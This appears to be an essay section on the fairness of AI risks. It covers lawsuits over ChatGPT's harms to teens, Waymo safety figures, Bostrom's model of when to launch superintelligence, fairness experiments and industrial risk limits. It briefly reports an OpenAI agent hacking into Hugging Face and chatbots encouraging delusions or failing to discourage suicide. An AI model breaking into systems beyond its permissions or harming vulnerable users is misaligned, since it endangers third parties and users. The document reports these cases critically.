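Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and lawyers for four private individuals filed further suits the same day. According to Bernard and Hendrix in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the states' main charge is that the company described its products as safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

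OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

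Even if every allegation is true, the lawsuits cannot show whether children gain or lose overall, because they describe bad outcomes without counting the conversations that helped. A court could also find that OpenAI misled parents without deciding whether their children were better off.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the nonprofit Common Sense Media and partly funded by the AI industry, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version was released. The new version still refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it failed to refer users in crisis to help in more than one in four cases where it should have. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, none of which received an alert.

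OpenAI disputes the result about alerts. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company said alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that none had produced a prompt alert.

With so many users, someone is almost certain to suffer severe harm, so the pattern for teenagers as a whole resembles case A. People already in crisis are more like the known group in case C because they bear much of the danger.

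Most teenagers plausibly gain something. They average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without a break, according to OpenAI figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). That could still be nearly 20,000 heavy users in every million. OpenAI also reports that teenagers with the new version send more messages about education, but the Institute found that they can skip the tutoring by choosing "Show me the answer".

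Small benefits justify only very small risks of death. Suppose a death is 100,000 times as bad as missing a year of homework help. Then teenagers gain from the chatbot only if it causes less than about one death a year for every 100,000 of them. Neither the lawsuits nor the Institute's tests provide the actual rate.

It is less clear whether people in crisis gain. A chatbot could save someone who would have told nobody else, or it could replace a conversation with a friend or doctor who would have responded better. The one-in-four rate of missed referrals is consistent with either outcome, because the tests compared two versions of ChatGPT with each other, not with what users would have done without it.

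The company has to recognise vulnerable users before it can give them extra protection. The Institute's testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged the stated age, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

### People who depend on poorly defended computer systems

A cyberattack can harm people who have never used an AI system, such as patients whose hospital loses access to its records. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked into another AI company, which Bernard and Hendrix identify as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The states cite the incident in their lawsuits, and Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa has made a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that a review of its other misaligned models had found nothing close to this incident.

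The pattern of harm depends on the attack. If criminals use AI to attack many organisations separately, some attacks will almost certainly succeed, but nobody knows which organisations will be harmed, as in case A. If thousands of organisations rely on the same faulty software, they may all fail together, as in case B. An organisation that runs old software and has no security staff is easier to identify in advance as a likely victim, and the people who depend on it resemble the known group in case C.

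An AI system that finds security flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, so the people it puts at risk could also gain from it. A large bank can repair its systems quickly, but a small hospital may have nobody to do the work. The hospital's patients are most likely to gain if software makers get the system first, fix the flaws it finds, and deliver the repairs automatically. If attackers get the same capability before the repairs arrive, the patients bear more risk and may receive little in return.

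The experts' 21% estimate cannot settle this, because it covers everything from cheap malware to biological and autonomous weapons. The experts also rated the vulnerability of whole sectors, without comparing well-defended organisations with poorly defended ones. They rated national security among the most vulnerable sectors, alongside information and finance, partly because it is a target for AI-enabled attacks. Good defences may therefore reduce the danger but not remove it.

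### Young workers in exposed jobs

Young workers may be vulnerable because employers often give beginners the routine tasks that AI can take over first. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, warn that automation can displace workers or push them into more precarious jobs. The experts' 11% estimate for inequality and unemployment is for society as a whole, with no separate figure for young people.

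A weak economy can also reduce hiring of young people, so a fall in their hiring would not by itself show that AI was responsible. A more informative comparison would be between young people in jobs that AI can largely do and people of the same age in jobs that it cannot. Even then, the gap could widen because the first group is losing work or because the second is gaining it.

This kind of harm is closest to case C, because people can often tell which occupations are at risk. Losses within an occupation are also correlated, since many employers can adopt the same system at once. A young person who loses one job may find that similar employers have stopped hiring.

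Young workers could still gain over their whole lives. They have more years than older people to benefit from better medicine and cheaper services, and many can retrain. The 20% limit in case C also assumes that losing a career means falling to 10. If it meant falling only to 40, the group would gain at any risk below 50%. But if AI kept eliminating the jobs that people retrained for, the loss could become permanent.

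### Driverless cars

Waymo's driverless taxis allow a more direct test, because both human drivers and driverless cars have crash records. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers in the same areas, across 220 million miles driven through March 2026. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that the company's September update, which covers 271 million miles, gives the same percentage, a difference of 841 injury crashes. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 185 for Waymo.

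Pedestrians and cyclists matter most for fairness, because they face the risk without getting the ride. Waymo's figures to March show 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 84% fewer involving cyclists. According to Waymo's summary, an earlier study by company researchers found similar reductions over 56.7 million miles, 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists. That study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, matched the human figures to the vehicles, roads and places in the Waymo data.

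These reductions are per mile, so pedestrians would gain less if cheap driverless taxis led to more driving. But because the rate of injury crashes with pedestrians is 93% lower for driverless cars, they would have to drive about 14 miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before the number of these crashes rose.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group independent of Waymo, also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president said the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The study covered 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to police. Lewinsky, in *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, puts the reduction in injury crashes at 81%.

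The benefit varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, on a small sample (Benzinga, 2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) add in *Rise of the machines* that differences in crash reporting make the comparison difficult.

If these results hold, both passengers and other road users have a lower expected risk of injury, so ex ante leximin accepts the cars. Ex post leximin accepts them too if the injuries are about equally severe. Some people will suffer injuries they would have avoided with human drivers, but fewer will end up in the worst positions. In case A, by contrast, nobody would be at 10 if the developer held the system back.

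The crash data leave out taxi drivers who lose their income. The data are also weak evidence about very rare disasters. If some type of accident had never happened in 271 million miles, we could conclude only that it probably happens less than once every 90 million miles. A faulty software update could affect a whole fleet at once, and we could learn little about that risk from miles driven before the update.

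### Who is worst off without the release

How we judge driverless cars also depends on what we compare them with. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that being safer than human drivers is still an "unlivable standard". A city that reduced traffic or improved its buses might protect pedestrians better than one that only replaced its human drivers.

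Under leximin, whose gains and losses take priority also depends on how well off each group would be without the release. Suppose one group would be at level 5 without an AI system and another at 50. Releasing it would raise the first group to 6 and would certainly lower the second to 10. Leximin ranks release higher because the lowest level rises from 5 to 6. Even worst-case maximin, which ruled out every release in the original example, allows this one.

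Most other views reject the release if these are the only groups affected. Total well-being falls from 55 to 16, and the sum of square roots falls from about 9.3 to 5.6. Under contractualism, the harmed group also has a much stronger complaint, because it loses 40 while the other group gains 1. Leximin gives priority to the worst off, and the people harmed by a release may never be among them.

Adding a worse-off group can also remove the veto in case A. Suppose its members would be at 5 without the release and at 6 with it, whatever happens to the other 100. The bottom rank then rises from 5 to 6 in every state, so ex post leximin accepts the release. The original veto depended on the assumption that everyone started at 50.

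A very small change in the worst-off group's level can reverse this verdict. If that group stayed at 5, leximin would compare the second-lowest levels, which are 10 with the release and 50 without it, and reject the release. It would also reject the release if the worst-off group fell to 4.99.

A developer might therefore try to win approval by giving a little of its revenue to the world's poorest people. Leximin would still rank making the same payments without releasing the system higher, if anyone could afford to. But if the money depends on the release, leximin allows a severe harm to one group in return for a tiny benefit to another. Preventing this requires a separate protection for the people at risk, such as Morgan-Knapp's condition that nobody should lose in expectation.

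Outside the example, the people worst off without AI probably include those in extreme poverty and those who will die young from treatable diseases. They may also include some of the people whom AI endangers. Someone in a suicidal crisis could already be as badly off as the people at 5 in the example, and so could a patient whose hospital can afford neither good medicine nor good computer security. Leximin would then give priority to the people for whom the balance of benefit and risk is hardest to measure.

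There is some evidence that access to AI is spreading. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes a user base that is becoming more global and diverse. But 1.2 billion users are only about 15% of the world's population, and people without electricity or an internet connection cannot use a chatbot. They could still benefit if AI made medicines cheaper or helped a local clinic, but user numbers would not measure those benefits.

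Access to AI also does not guarantee much benefit. Raman and colleagues point out that AI models for detecting melanoma are often more accurate on lighter skin. They note that underfunded schools may use AI tools to fill gaps in teaching even though their effect on learning is questionable. They argue that researchers cannot assess who gains and who loses unless companies disclose whom their systems serve and how people use them.

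Better evidence would come from comparing similar people with and without access. For example, a health service could give an AI adviser to randomly chosen clinics in a poor district and compare their patients' health with that of patients at the other clinics. Such a trial could show whether the poorest patients gained, but it would have to be very large to detect a rare fatal error.

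## The argument that launching superintelligence benefits everyone alive

People who will soon die of disease or old age are among the worst off today, so the case for a risky launch is strongest if success would save them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has developed this case in the most detail. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers AI far more capable than any human, which might cure diseases and reverse ageing but might also kill everyone. He argues that even a high risk of extinction can be worth taking.

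Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having surgery for severe heart disease, which he thinks is a better comparison than the one critics often make, Russian roulette. The operation could kill the patient at once, but without it they will probably die within months, and success would bring many healthy years. Holding back is not safe either, since about 170,000 people die every day.

The argument takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom does not claim that this view settles when to launch, and he leaves the interests of future people for later work.

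### The 97% threshold

The simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that after a successful launch, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has probability x of failing and killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x is below about 97%.

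More generally, let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

If success added only 20 years, raising life expectancy from 40 to 60, the threshold would be 33.3%. If it also made each year twice as good, the threshold would be 66.7%.

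In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says it would be misleading to conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and it ignores many other considerations.

### Who would lose

The 97% threshold is for someone with the average 40 years left to live. The table uses Bostrom's calculation to show the highest risk at which a launch would raise life expectancy for each of three people with different numbers of years left.

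| Years left without a launch | Success gives everyone 1,400 years | Success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.6% | 80% |
| 40 | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| 60 | 95.7% | 25% |

With the large gain, all three people benefit at any risk below 95.7%, so the argument does not depend on averaging across people. With the modest gain, all three benefit only if the risk is below 25%. At 30%, the person with 5 years left would expect 17.5 and the person with 40 years left would expect 42, but the person with 60 years left would expect only 56. Young, healthy people lose out because they have the most years to lose if the launch fails.

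These figures also assume that everyone would receive the new treatments. Anyone who did not would share the risk of extinction and gain no extra years, however much the average rose. Bostrom does not analyse how countries or social classes would divide the benefits.

### How long to wait

Instead of choosing between now and never, a developer could wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk falls by a fixed percentage each year. If p₀ is the risk today and r is its continuous rate of decline, the delay that gives the highest life expectancy is:

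t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, an immediate launch is best.

For example, suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. Waiting one year cuts the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people die from other causes during that year. An immediate launch would have had a 20% chance of killing them anyway, so in expectation waiting deprives about 2% of the population of a long life. The gain and loss almost cancel out, and the best delay is only eight months.

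| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay before launch is short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done. It is often also short when safety improves slowly, because waiting achieves little. The risk at launch can still be high. For example, if the risk starts high and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when it reaches about 19%.

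The best delay also depends on how people value future years. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year. The basic model then favours launching now. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, launching now is best again. If, in addition, each extra year matters less the more years someone has already gained, the best delay is 4.4 years.

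Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. In a more detailed model, it is therefore often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years. When the model includes safety tests, it is best to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

### Priority for the worse off

The best delay is longer for people with more years left to live. If the risk is 50% now and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 12.7 years for someone with 60 years left and 9.4 years for someone with 40. For someone with 5 years left, it is best to launch now, because they have only about a 15% chance of surviving for 9.4 years.

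Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay before launch. Old and sick people may not live to see a safer launch, and people whose lives are going badly have less to lose and more to gain. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger on average.

This argument depends on who counts as worse off. If about 70 years make a full life and further years add little, the young deserve priority and the best delay is much longer. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

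The acceptable risk also depends on the form of priority. Suppose three groups of equal size have 5, 40 and 60 years left, and the choice is to launch now or never. The table shows the highest extinction risk at which each rule permits a launch, counting each remaining year as one unit of well-being unless stated otherwise.

| Rule | Success gives everyone 1,400 years | Success adds 20 years |
|---|---|---|
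| Expected total | 97.5% | 36.4% |
| Ex ante prioritarianism, using square roots | 97.9% | 43.5% |
| Ordinary ex post prioritarianism, using square roots | 85.5% | 24.8% |
| Ex ante and ex post leximin | 99.6% | 80% |
| Both leximin rules, including years already lived | 95.7% | 25% |
| Worst-case maximin | None | None |

Ex ante prioritarianism permits more risk than utilitarianism does, as Bostrom's argument suggests, while ordinary ex post prioritarianism permits less because it gives extra weight to the outcome in which everyone dies.

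The leximin rules allow the most risk when we count only remaining years, because without a launch the worst-off group has only 5 years left and so has little to lose. At a 50% risk with the modest gain, the rules favor the launch because it raises that group's expected remaining years from 5 to 12.5, even though the other groups' fall from 40 to 30 and from 60 to 40. The two rules agree because extinction is a shared loss, as in case B, and no two groups swap ranks.

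The rules are more cautious if well-being includes the years people have already lived. Suppose the groups are aged 80, 40 and 20, and would live to 85, 80 and 80 without a launch. If the launch failed, the youngest group would be the worst off, because they would die at 20. With the modest gain, leximin would accept a risk of up to 25%, which is the youngest group's own limit. With the large gain, it would still accept a risk of up to 95.7%.

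### Extinction compared with separate deaths

Ex post leximin is much stricter about losses that fall on only some people. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares a 97% chance that everyone dies with a plan certain to kill a random 97% of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy is 42 years either way, so the simple model rates them equally. Bostrom replies that the second plan gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, which matters to some egalitarians.

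If everyone has at least 5 years left without a launch, ex post leximin accepts the 97% risk of extinction, because the worst-off can expect 42 years with a launch. It rejects the random killing because some people are certain to have no years left, and it would do so even if only one person in a million were killed.

The commenter ranks the two options the other way because survivors of the random killing could have descendants. Fleurbaey attributes the wish to avoid shared catastrophe to this concern and would count later generations among the people at risk.

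Counting future people can greatly change the utilitarian result. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), cites an earlier estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. If each lived for 80 years, and superintelligence did not improve or lengthen their lives, launching would raise the expected total only at an extinction risk below about 1 in 74,000. If superintelligence also removed, say, a 5% chance of extinction from other causes, that limit would rise to about 5%.

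Leximin depends on how badly off the worst-off are, so adding billions of future people at the same low level makes little difference. Suppose people who never exist count as having no years. With the modest gain, the limit stays at 80% if we count only remaining years, because extinction already leaves everyone alive today with none. If we count whole lives, the limit falls from 25% to 20%.

*Catastrophic climate change, population ethics and intergenerational equity* (Méjean, Pottier and colleagues, including Fleurbaey, 2020) found a related effect in a model of climate policy, where greater inequality aversion reduces the benefit of lowering the risk of extinction. Someone who wants strong protection against extinction therefore needs to value how many people get to live, because concern for the worst-off is not enough even when it includes future people.

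Defenders of person-affecting views deny that failing to create happy people is a loss of this kind. On these views, we may create people who would have good lives, but we have no duty to do so. Thornley (2024) argues against every version of this position in *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*.

Fleurbaey's explanation of why people want to avoid shared catastrophe is probably incomplete. Even if nobody could have children any more, people might still think it worse for everyone to die together than for the same number to die separately, because they want their friends and their life's work to outlast them. These are interests of people alive today, and a count of remaining years leaves them out.

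### What people want besides a longer life

Häggström makes a similar objection in *Full speed ahead!*, a direct response to Bostrom. He argues that the models cover little except each person's own well-being. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000.

Bostrom considers people's concern for others. Grandparents might want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people might want an earlier one to save their parents, and Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this covers only concern for people alive today, although many of them also care about future generations.

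Even a modest concern for future generations can greatly lengthen the delay. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the commenter who described the random killing also considered a case where the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The commenter calculated that if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, the delay would increase from 8 months to 11 years. Average life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to 6%.

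That sacrifice would fall mostly on the old. Someone expected to live 5 more years would have an 11% chance of surviving the 11-year wait, and their life expectancy would drop from about 1,000 years to 150. A young person who favors waiting to protect future generations is also asking older people to give up most of what they could gain.

### Doubtful assumptions

Bostrom admits he chose the figure of 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily. He used it to answer critics who assume that a high risk of extinction must lower life expectancy. The discount rate matters more than the exact length of life. A 3% annual discount rate lowers the threshold in the simple model from 97% to 44%, and even an endless life would raise it only to about 45%.

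The simple model also assumes that failure means immediate death. Several commenters worry about worse outcomes, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch led to lives as bad as the 1,400-year lives would be good, the threshold would fall to just under 50% for each of the three people in the first table. Leximin would be more cautious too, because the worst-off people after such a launch would be worse off than anyone who simply dies.

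Death rates might also fall without superintelligence, which Bostrom agrees would justify waiting. If we knew they would fall by 90% within five years, we could expect about as many deaths during a 50-year wait for a safer launch as we would now expect in less than 10 years. He models the effect of death rates falling before the launch, but does not estimate how likely that is. One commenter considers this a serious gap, because the argument is much weaker if ordinary medical research could save most of the same people.

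### Who may decide

Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a launch should require agreement from a solid majority of the world's population. In reply to the broader worry about recklessness, Bostrom stresses that his models do not by themselves support any policy. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He sees less danger in a pause by a leading developer, which would end when a competitor caught up.

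AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) argues that many of the people who run AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise the well-being of all sentient beings. If AIs could feel much more pleasure than humans, this theory could imply that AIs should replace us. Bostrom's model does not imply this, because it counts only people who are alive now. But the essay also objects to a small group risking everyone's future on the basis of a theory that most people reject, and that objection applies to any company that launches superintelligence because of Bostrom's calculations.

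Even a company that sets a strict limit on risk cannot guarantee that humanity stays within it. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. If developers instead applied that limit to each new model, and each model carried an independent 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A limit on extinction risk therefore has to cover all developers' releases together, which no single company can enforce.

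## What people and safety regulators choose when chances and outcomes conflict

Häggström demands majority consent, so it matters what kinds of risk the public would accept as fair. Economists have studied this on a small scale by letting people divide lottery tickets and winnings, with real money at stake.

### Giving away a chance

Someone who cares only about final outcomes has no reason to share the chances of winning an indivisible prize, because one person will get everything and the other nothing however the chances are split. Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, tested this prediction on 152 students at the University of Maryland. Half of them each divided 100 tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. In one task, each token carried a 1% chance of winning the only prize, worth $10. Of these students, 43% gave some tokens away, and the average gift was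 18 tokens. When the tokens were worth money instead of chances, the average gift was 21.

Brock and colleagues concluded that concern for chances cannot be the whole explanation either. In another task, students kept ordinary money, but whatever they gave became lottery tickets for the partner. They gave less, although the tickets had the same expected value as money. Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment also titled *Dictating the Risk*, consider this weak evidence, partly because people who dislike risk may value a ticket at less than its expected value. Beaud, Lefebvre and Rosaz (2023), in *Other-Regarding Preferences and Giving Decision in a Risky Environment*, found that the recipient's exposure to risk had no significant effect on giving.

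A cleaner test of concern for outcomes keeps everyone's chances fixed and changes only whether people win and lose together. Feldman and López Vargas (2023), in *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, ran this kind of test online with 158 participants through a university in Lima. Each participant chose how much money to receive in each of two equally likely states, and could avoid all risk by choosing the same amount in both. In one version, an anonymous partner always received the same amount as the participant. In the other, the partner had the opposite luck, so whenever one did well the other did badly. Participants had the same options for their own money in both versions, but they made safe choices more than 50% more often when the partner had the opposite luck.

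The two versions differ in the same way as cases B and A. A participant who accepts a gamble when both people share the result, but refuses it when only one can win, is imposing a small version of the veto. The comparison is imperfect because participants could themselves lose, and may have wanted to avoid envy more than to protect anyone else. In a separate task, 50% to 60% of participants consistently gave up some of their own chances to improve their partner's. Feldman and López Vargas conclude that most people care about both chances and outcomes.

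### Changing the split after the draw

The regulator in case A approved the release because everyone had good chances, then withdrew the system once the victim was known. Many people do something similar in the laboratory. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) recruited 702 people for experiments in which participants divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. One of 20 tickets would win its holder $10. A computer had already handed out ten, usually unevenly, and the participant handed out the other ten.

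If the computer gave eight tickets to one family and two to the other, participants usually gave two to the first family and eight to the second, so that each had ten. The experimenters then revealed whether the winning ticket was among the ten the participant had given out. If it was, the participant could divide those ten again, and now usually gave each family five.

In the main version, participants revised 68.3% of their choices, mostly to an even split. Across four versions, they switched from equal overall chances to an even split of the remaining tickets in 44.3% of choices and kept equal overall chances in 17.2%. People who had already seen the problem from both sides behaved in much the same way.

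These revisions undo the equality that the first split created. Suppose the computer gave all ten of its tickets to family A and the participant gave the other ten to family B, so each family has a 50% chance. If the participant always divides their ten tickets again when one of them wins, family A also wins half of those draws, which raises its overall chance to 75%.

People who regretted these reversals should have welcomed a way to prevent them. Andreoni and colleagues let 72 participants give up the right to revise. Participants gave it up 40.6% of the time, insisted on keeping it 30.2% of the time, and were indifferent the rest of the time. But they were most inclined to give it up after an even split, which they were least likely to revise, so many may have just wanted to save time. In another version, participants had to plan their revisions before the draw, and many asked for an even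 split if one of their tickets won. Some explained their revision as "Same as before".

The participants seem to equalise whatever chances are still open when they act. Few count past chances as Epstein and Segal recommend. However, nobody in this experiment could equalise outcomes, because one family would get $10 and the other nothing whatever the participant did. The reversals are evidence about when people start counting chances, but they do not show whether people would refuse a gamble that is certain to produce a loser.

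### Sharing the winnings

Other experiments let people redistribute money after a gamble. In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) found that many participants looked only at whether people had started with equal opportunities, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Many also distinguished inequality due to luck from inequality due to choices. These findings held for both people with money at stake and impartial spectators.

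Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues (2025), in *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution*, extended this design in a study with 2,152 participants. Some chose between a certain 100 tokens and a gamble that paid either 300 or nothing. Spectators with no stake then divided the combined earnings of pairs of these people. When chance alone decided the gambles and nobody else was affected, the spectators fell into four main types:

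- 28% left the earnings as they were.
- 15% always divided them equally.
- 37% divided them equally only if both people had made the same choice.
- 17% divided them equally only if someone had ended up with nothing.

If two people took the same gamble and only one won, the last three types, about 69% of the spectators, would split the money equally. Most spectators therefore did not think that a fair chance beforehand justified leaving the loser with nothing.

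Spectators were more generous when another person had caused the loss. In one version, a third person decided whether to share the proceeds of the gamble or keep them all. Spectators left an average inequality of 0.41 in this version, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 in a matching version where chance decided. The share of spectators who helped only people with nothing rose from 18% to 32%. If this attitude extends to AI, people may feel that the victims of a careless developer deserve more help than the victims of an unforeseeable accident.

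Because these spectators could move money without losing any of it, their choices support compensating the victims of a risk but not forbidding the risk.

### Choosing principles for an AI assistant

In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind published five experiments, with 2,508 participants, based on Rawls's idea of choosing principles without knowing one's own position. Each participant belonged to a group whose members harvested trees, some from much denser fields than others. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should maximise the group's harvest, mainly by helping members with dense fields, or help the worst-placed members.

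People who did not know their own position were more likely to choose help for the worst-placed. They mentioned fairness more often, and their attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning how it would affect them. This is evidence that people give some priority to the worst-off when they do not know which choice would benefit them. It does not favour either leximin rule over the other, because the assistant did not expose anyone to a small risk of ruin.

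Findings like these can correct factual claims in moral arguments. If someone claims that everybody would accept a gamble that improves everyone's chances, the safe choices in Lima are evidence against that. A government can also learn from the findings that support for a policy may collapse once people know who has lost.

But a majority can be wrong about what is fair, and popular opinion is especially hard to use as a guide because the same people support one standard before the draw and another after it. The stakes were also small. Nobody had to weigh the ruin of one person against modest gains for 99 others, and someone who would give up a few dollars for equality might not give up a medical treatment.

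### Two kinds of limit on industrial risk

Safety regulators have had to make such judgements about deaths. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks from workplaces, including risks to the public. According to HSE, Sir Frank Layfield recommended in 1986, after the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of both "individual and social risk". A later HSE consultation document, quoted in *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, also says regulation must address both.

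HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people*, published in 2001, gives the following figures.

| | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk of death for a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk of death for anyone | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Highest tolerable risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 |

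When a risk falls between the tolerable and the broadly acceptable levels, a company must keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, safety reports for the most hazardous industrial sites should demonstrate that the company has done this. The risk consultants Burnup and Smith note that the 2001 document clearly defines the limits for individual risk but offers only guidance on risks to groups.

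The individual limits are an ex ante standard. HSE applies them to hypothetical people, such as someone who lives right beside a site, so a high risk to the nearest residents counts even when the town's average risk is low. This protects known groups like the one in case C. It is also stricter than ex ante leximin, because a person's gains cannot justify a risk above the limit. If the harm in the 100-group example were death and the 1% were a yearly risk, that risk would be 100 times the limit for the public, and HSE would consider the release intolerable in cases A, B and C.

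The limit on large accidents concerns outcomes, but it differs from ex post leximin. Suppose two chemical plants each stand near a town of 100,000 people. The first is certain to kill one resident a year, and everyone is equally likely to be the victim. Each resident's annual risk is 1 in 100,000, so the plant is within both limits, though its owner must still look for ways to make it safer. The second plant has a 1 in 4,000 chance each year of an explosion that kills 50 people. It breaks the limit on large accidents, although it kills one-eightieth as many people on average. Ex post leximin ranks the first plant as worse because someone dies there every year.

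Limits designed for factories also work poorly for products with many users. A yearly risk of death of one in a million for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would mean about 1,200 deaths a year. HSE would consider that risk broadly acceptable for each user, and the limit on large accidents would not apply if people died in separate incidents.

### Keeney's result

In 1980 the decision analyst Ralph Keeney proved that wanting to spread risk equally can conflict with wanting to avoid catastrophes. Suppose two workers have to do a dangerous job. Under one plan, Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe. Under another, each has an independent 50% risk of death. Both plans have one expected death. The second spreads the risk equally, but it also creates a 25% chance that both workers die.

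Under the second plan, there is a 50% chance that exactly one worker dies, a 25% chance that neither does, and a 25% chance that both do. The number of deaths differs from the first plan's single death only when it is zero or two, which are equally likely. Someone who judges plans by the number of deaths and prefers the second plan must therefore prefer an even gamble between no deaths and two deaths to one certain death. Someone who wants to avoid catastrophes has the opposite preference.

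Keeney's proof assumes that people's risks are independent and that the value of an outcome depends only on how many people die. The objection in Diamond's coin example also applies to the second assumption. It makes drawing lots for a job that is certain to kill one person no better than choosing Ann outright, even though drawing lots would spread the risk equally with no chance of two deaths.

An AI developer could face a similar choice. If every user depends on the same model, one fault may harm them all, as in case B. If the developer instead gave each of the 100 groups a different model with an independent 1% risk, harm to everyone would become extremely unlikely, but the chance of harm to at least one group would rise from 1% to about 63%. A regulator who fears large accidents would prefer separate models. Ex post leximin would rank the shared model higher, and ex ante leximin would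 rank the two options equally.

### What frontier AI rules limit

Rules for frontier AI mostly concern large disasters. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The number of people is close to HSE's, but the law sets no maximum probability like HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce such risks.

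The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar gap. Companies that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept. They must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each company defines the risk levels itself, mainly in terms of what a model can do.

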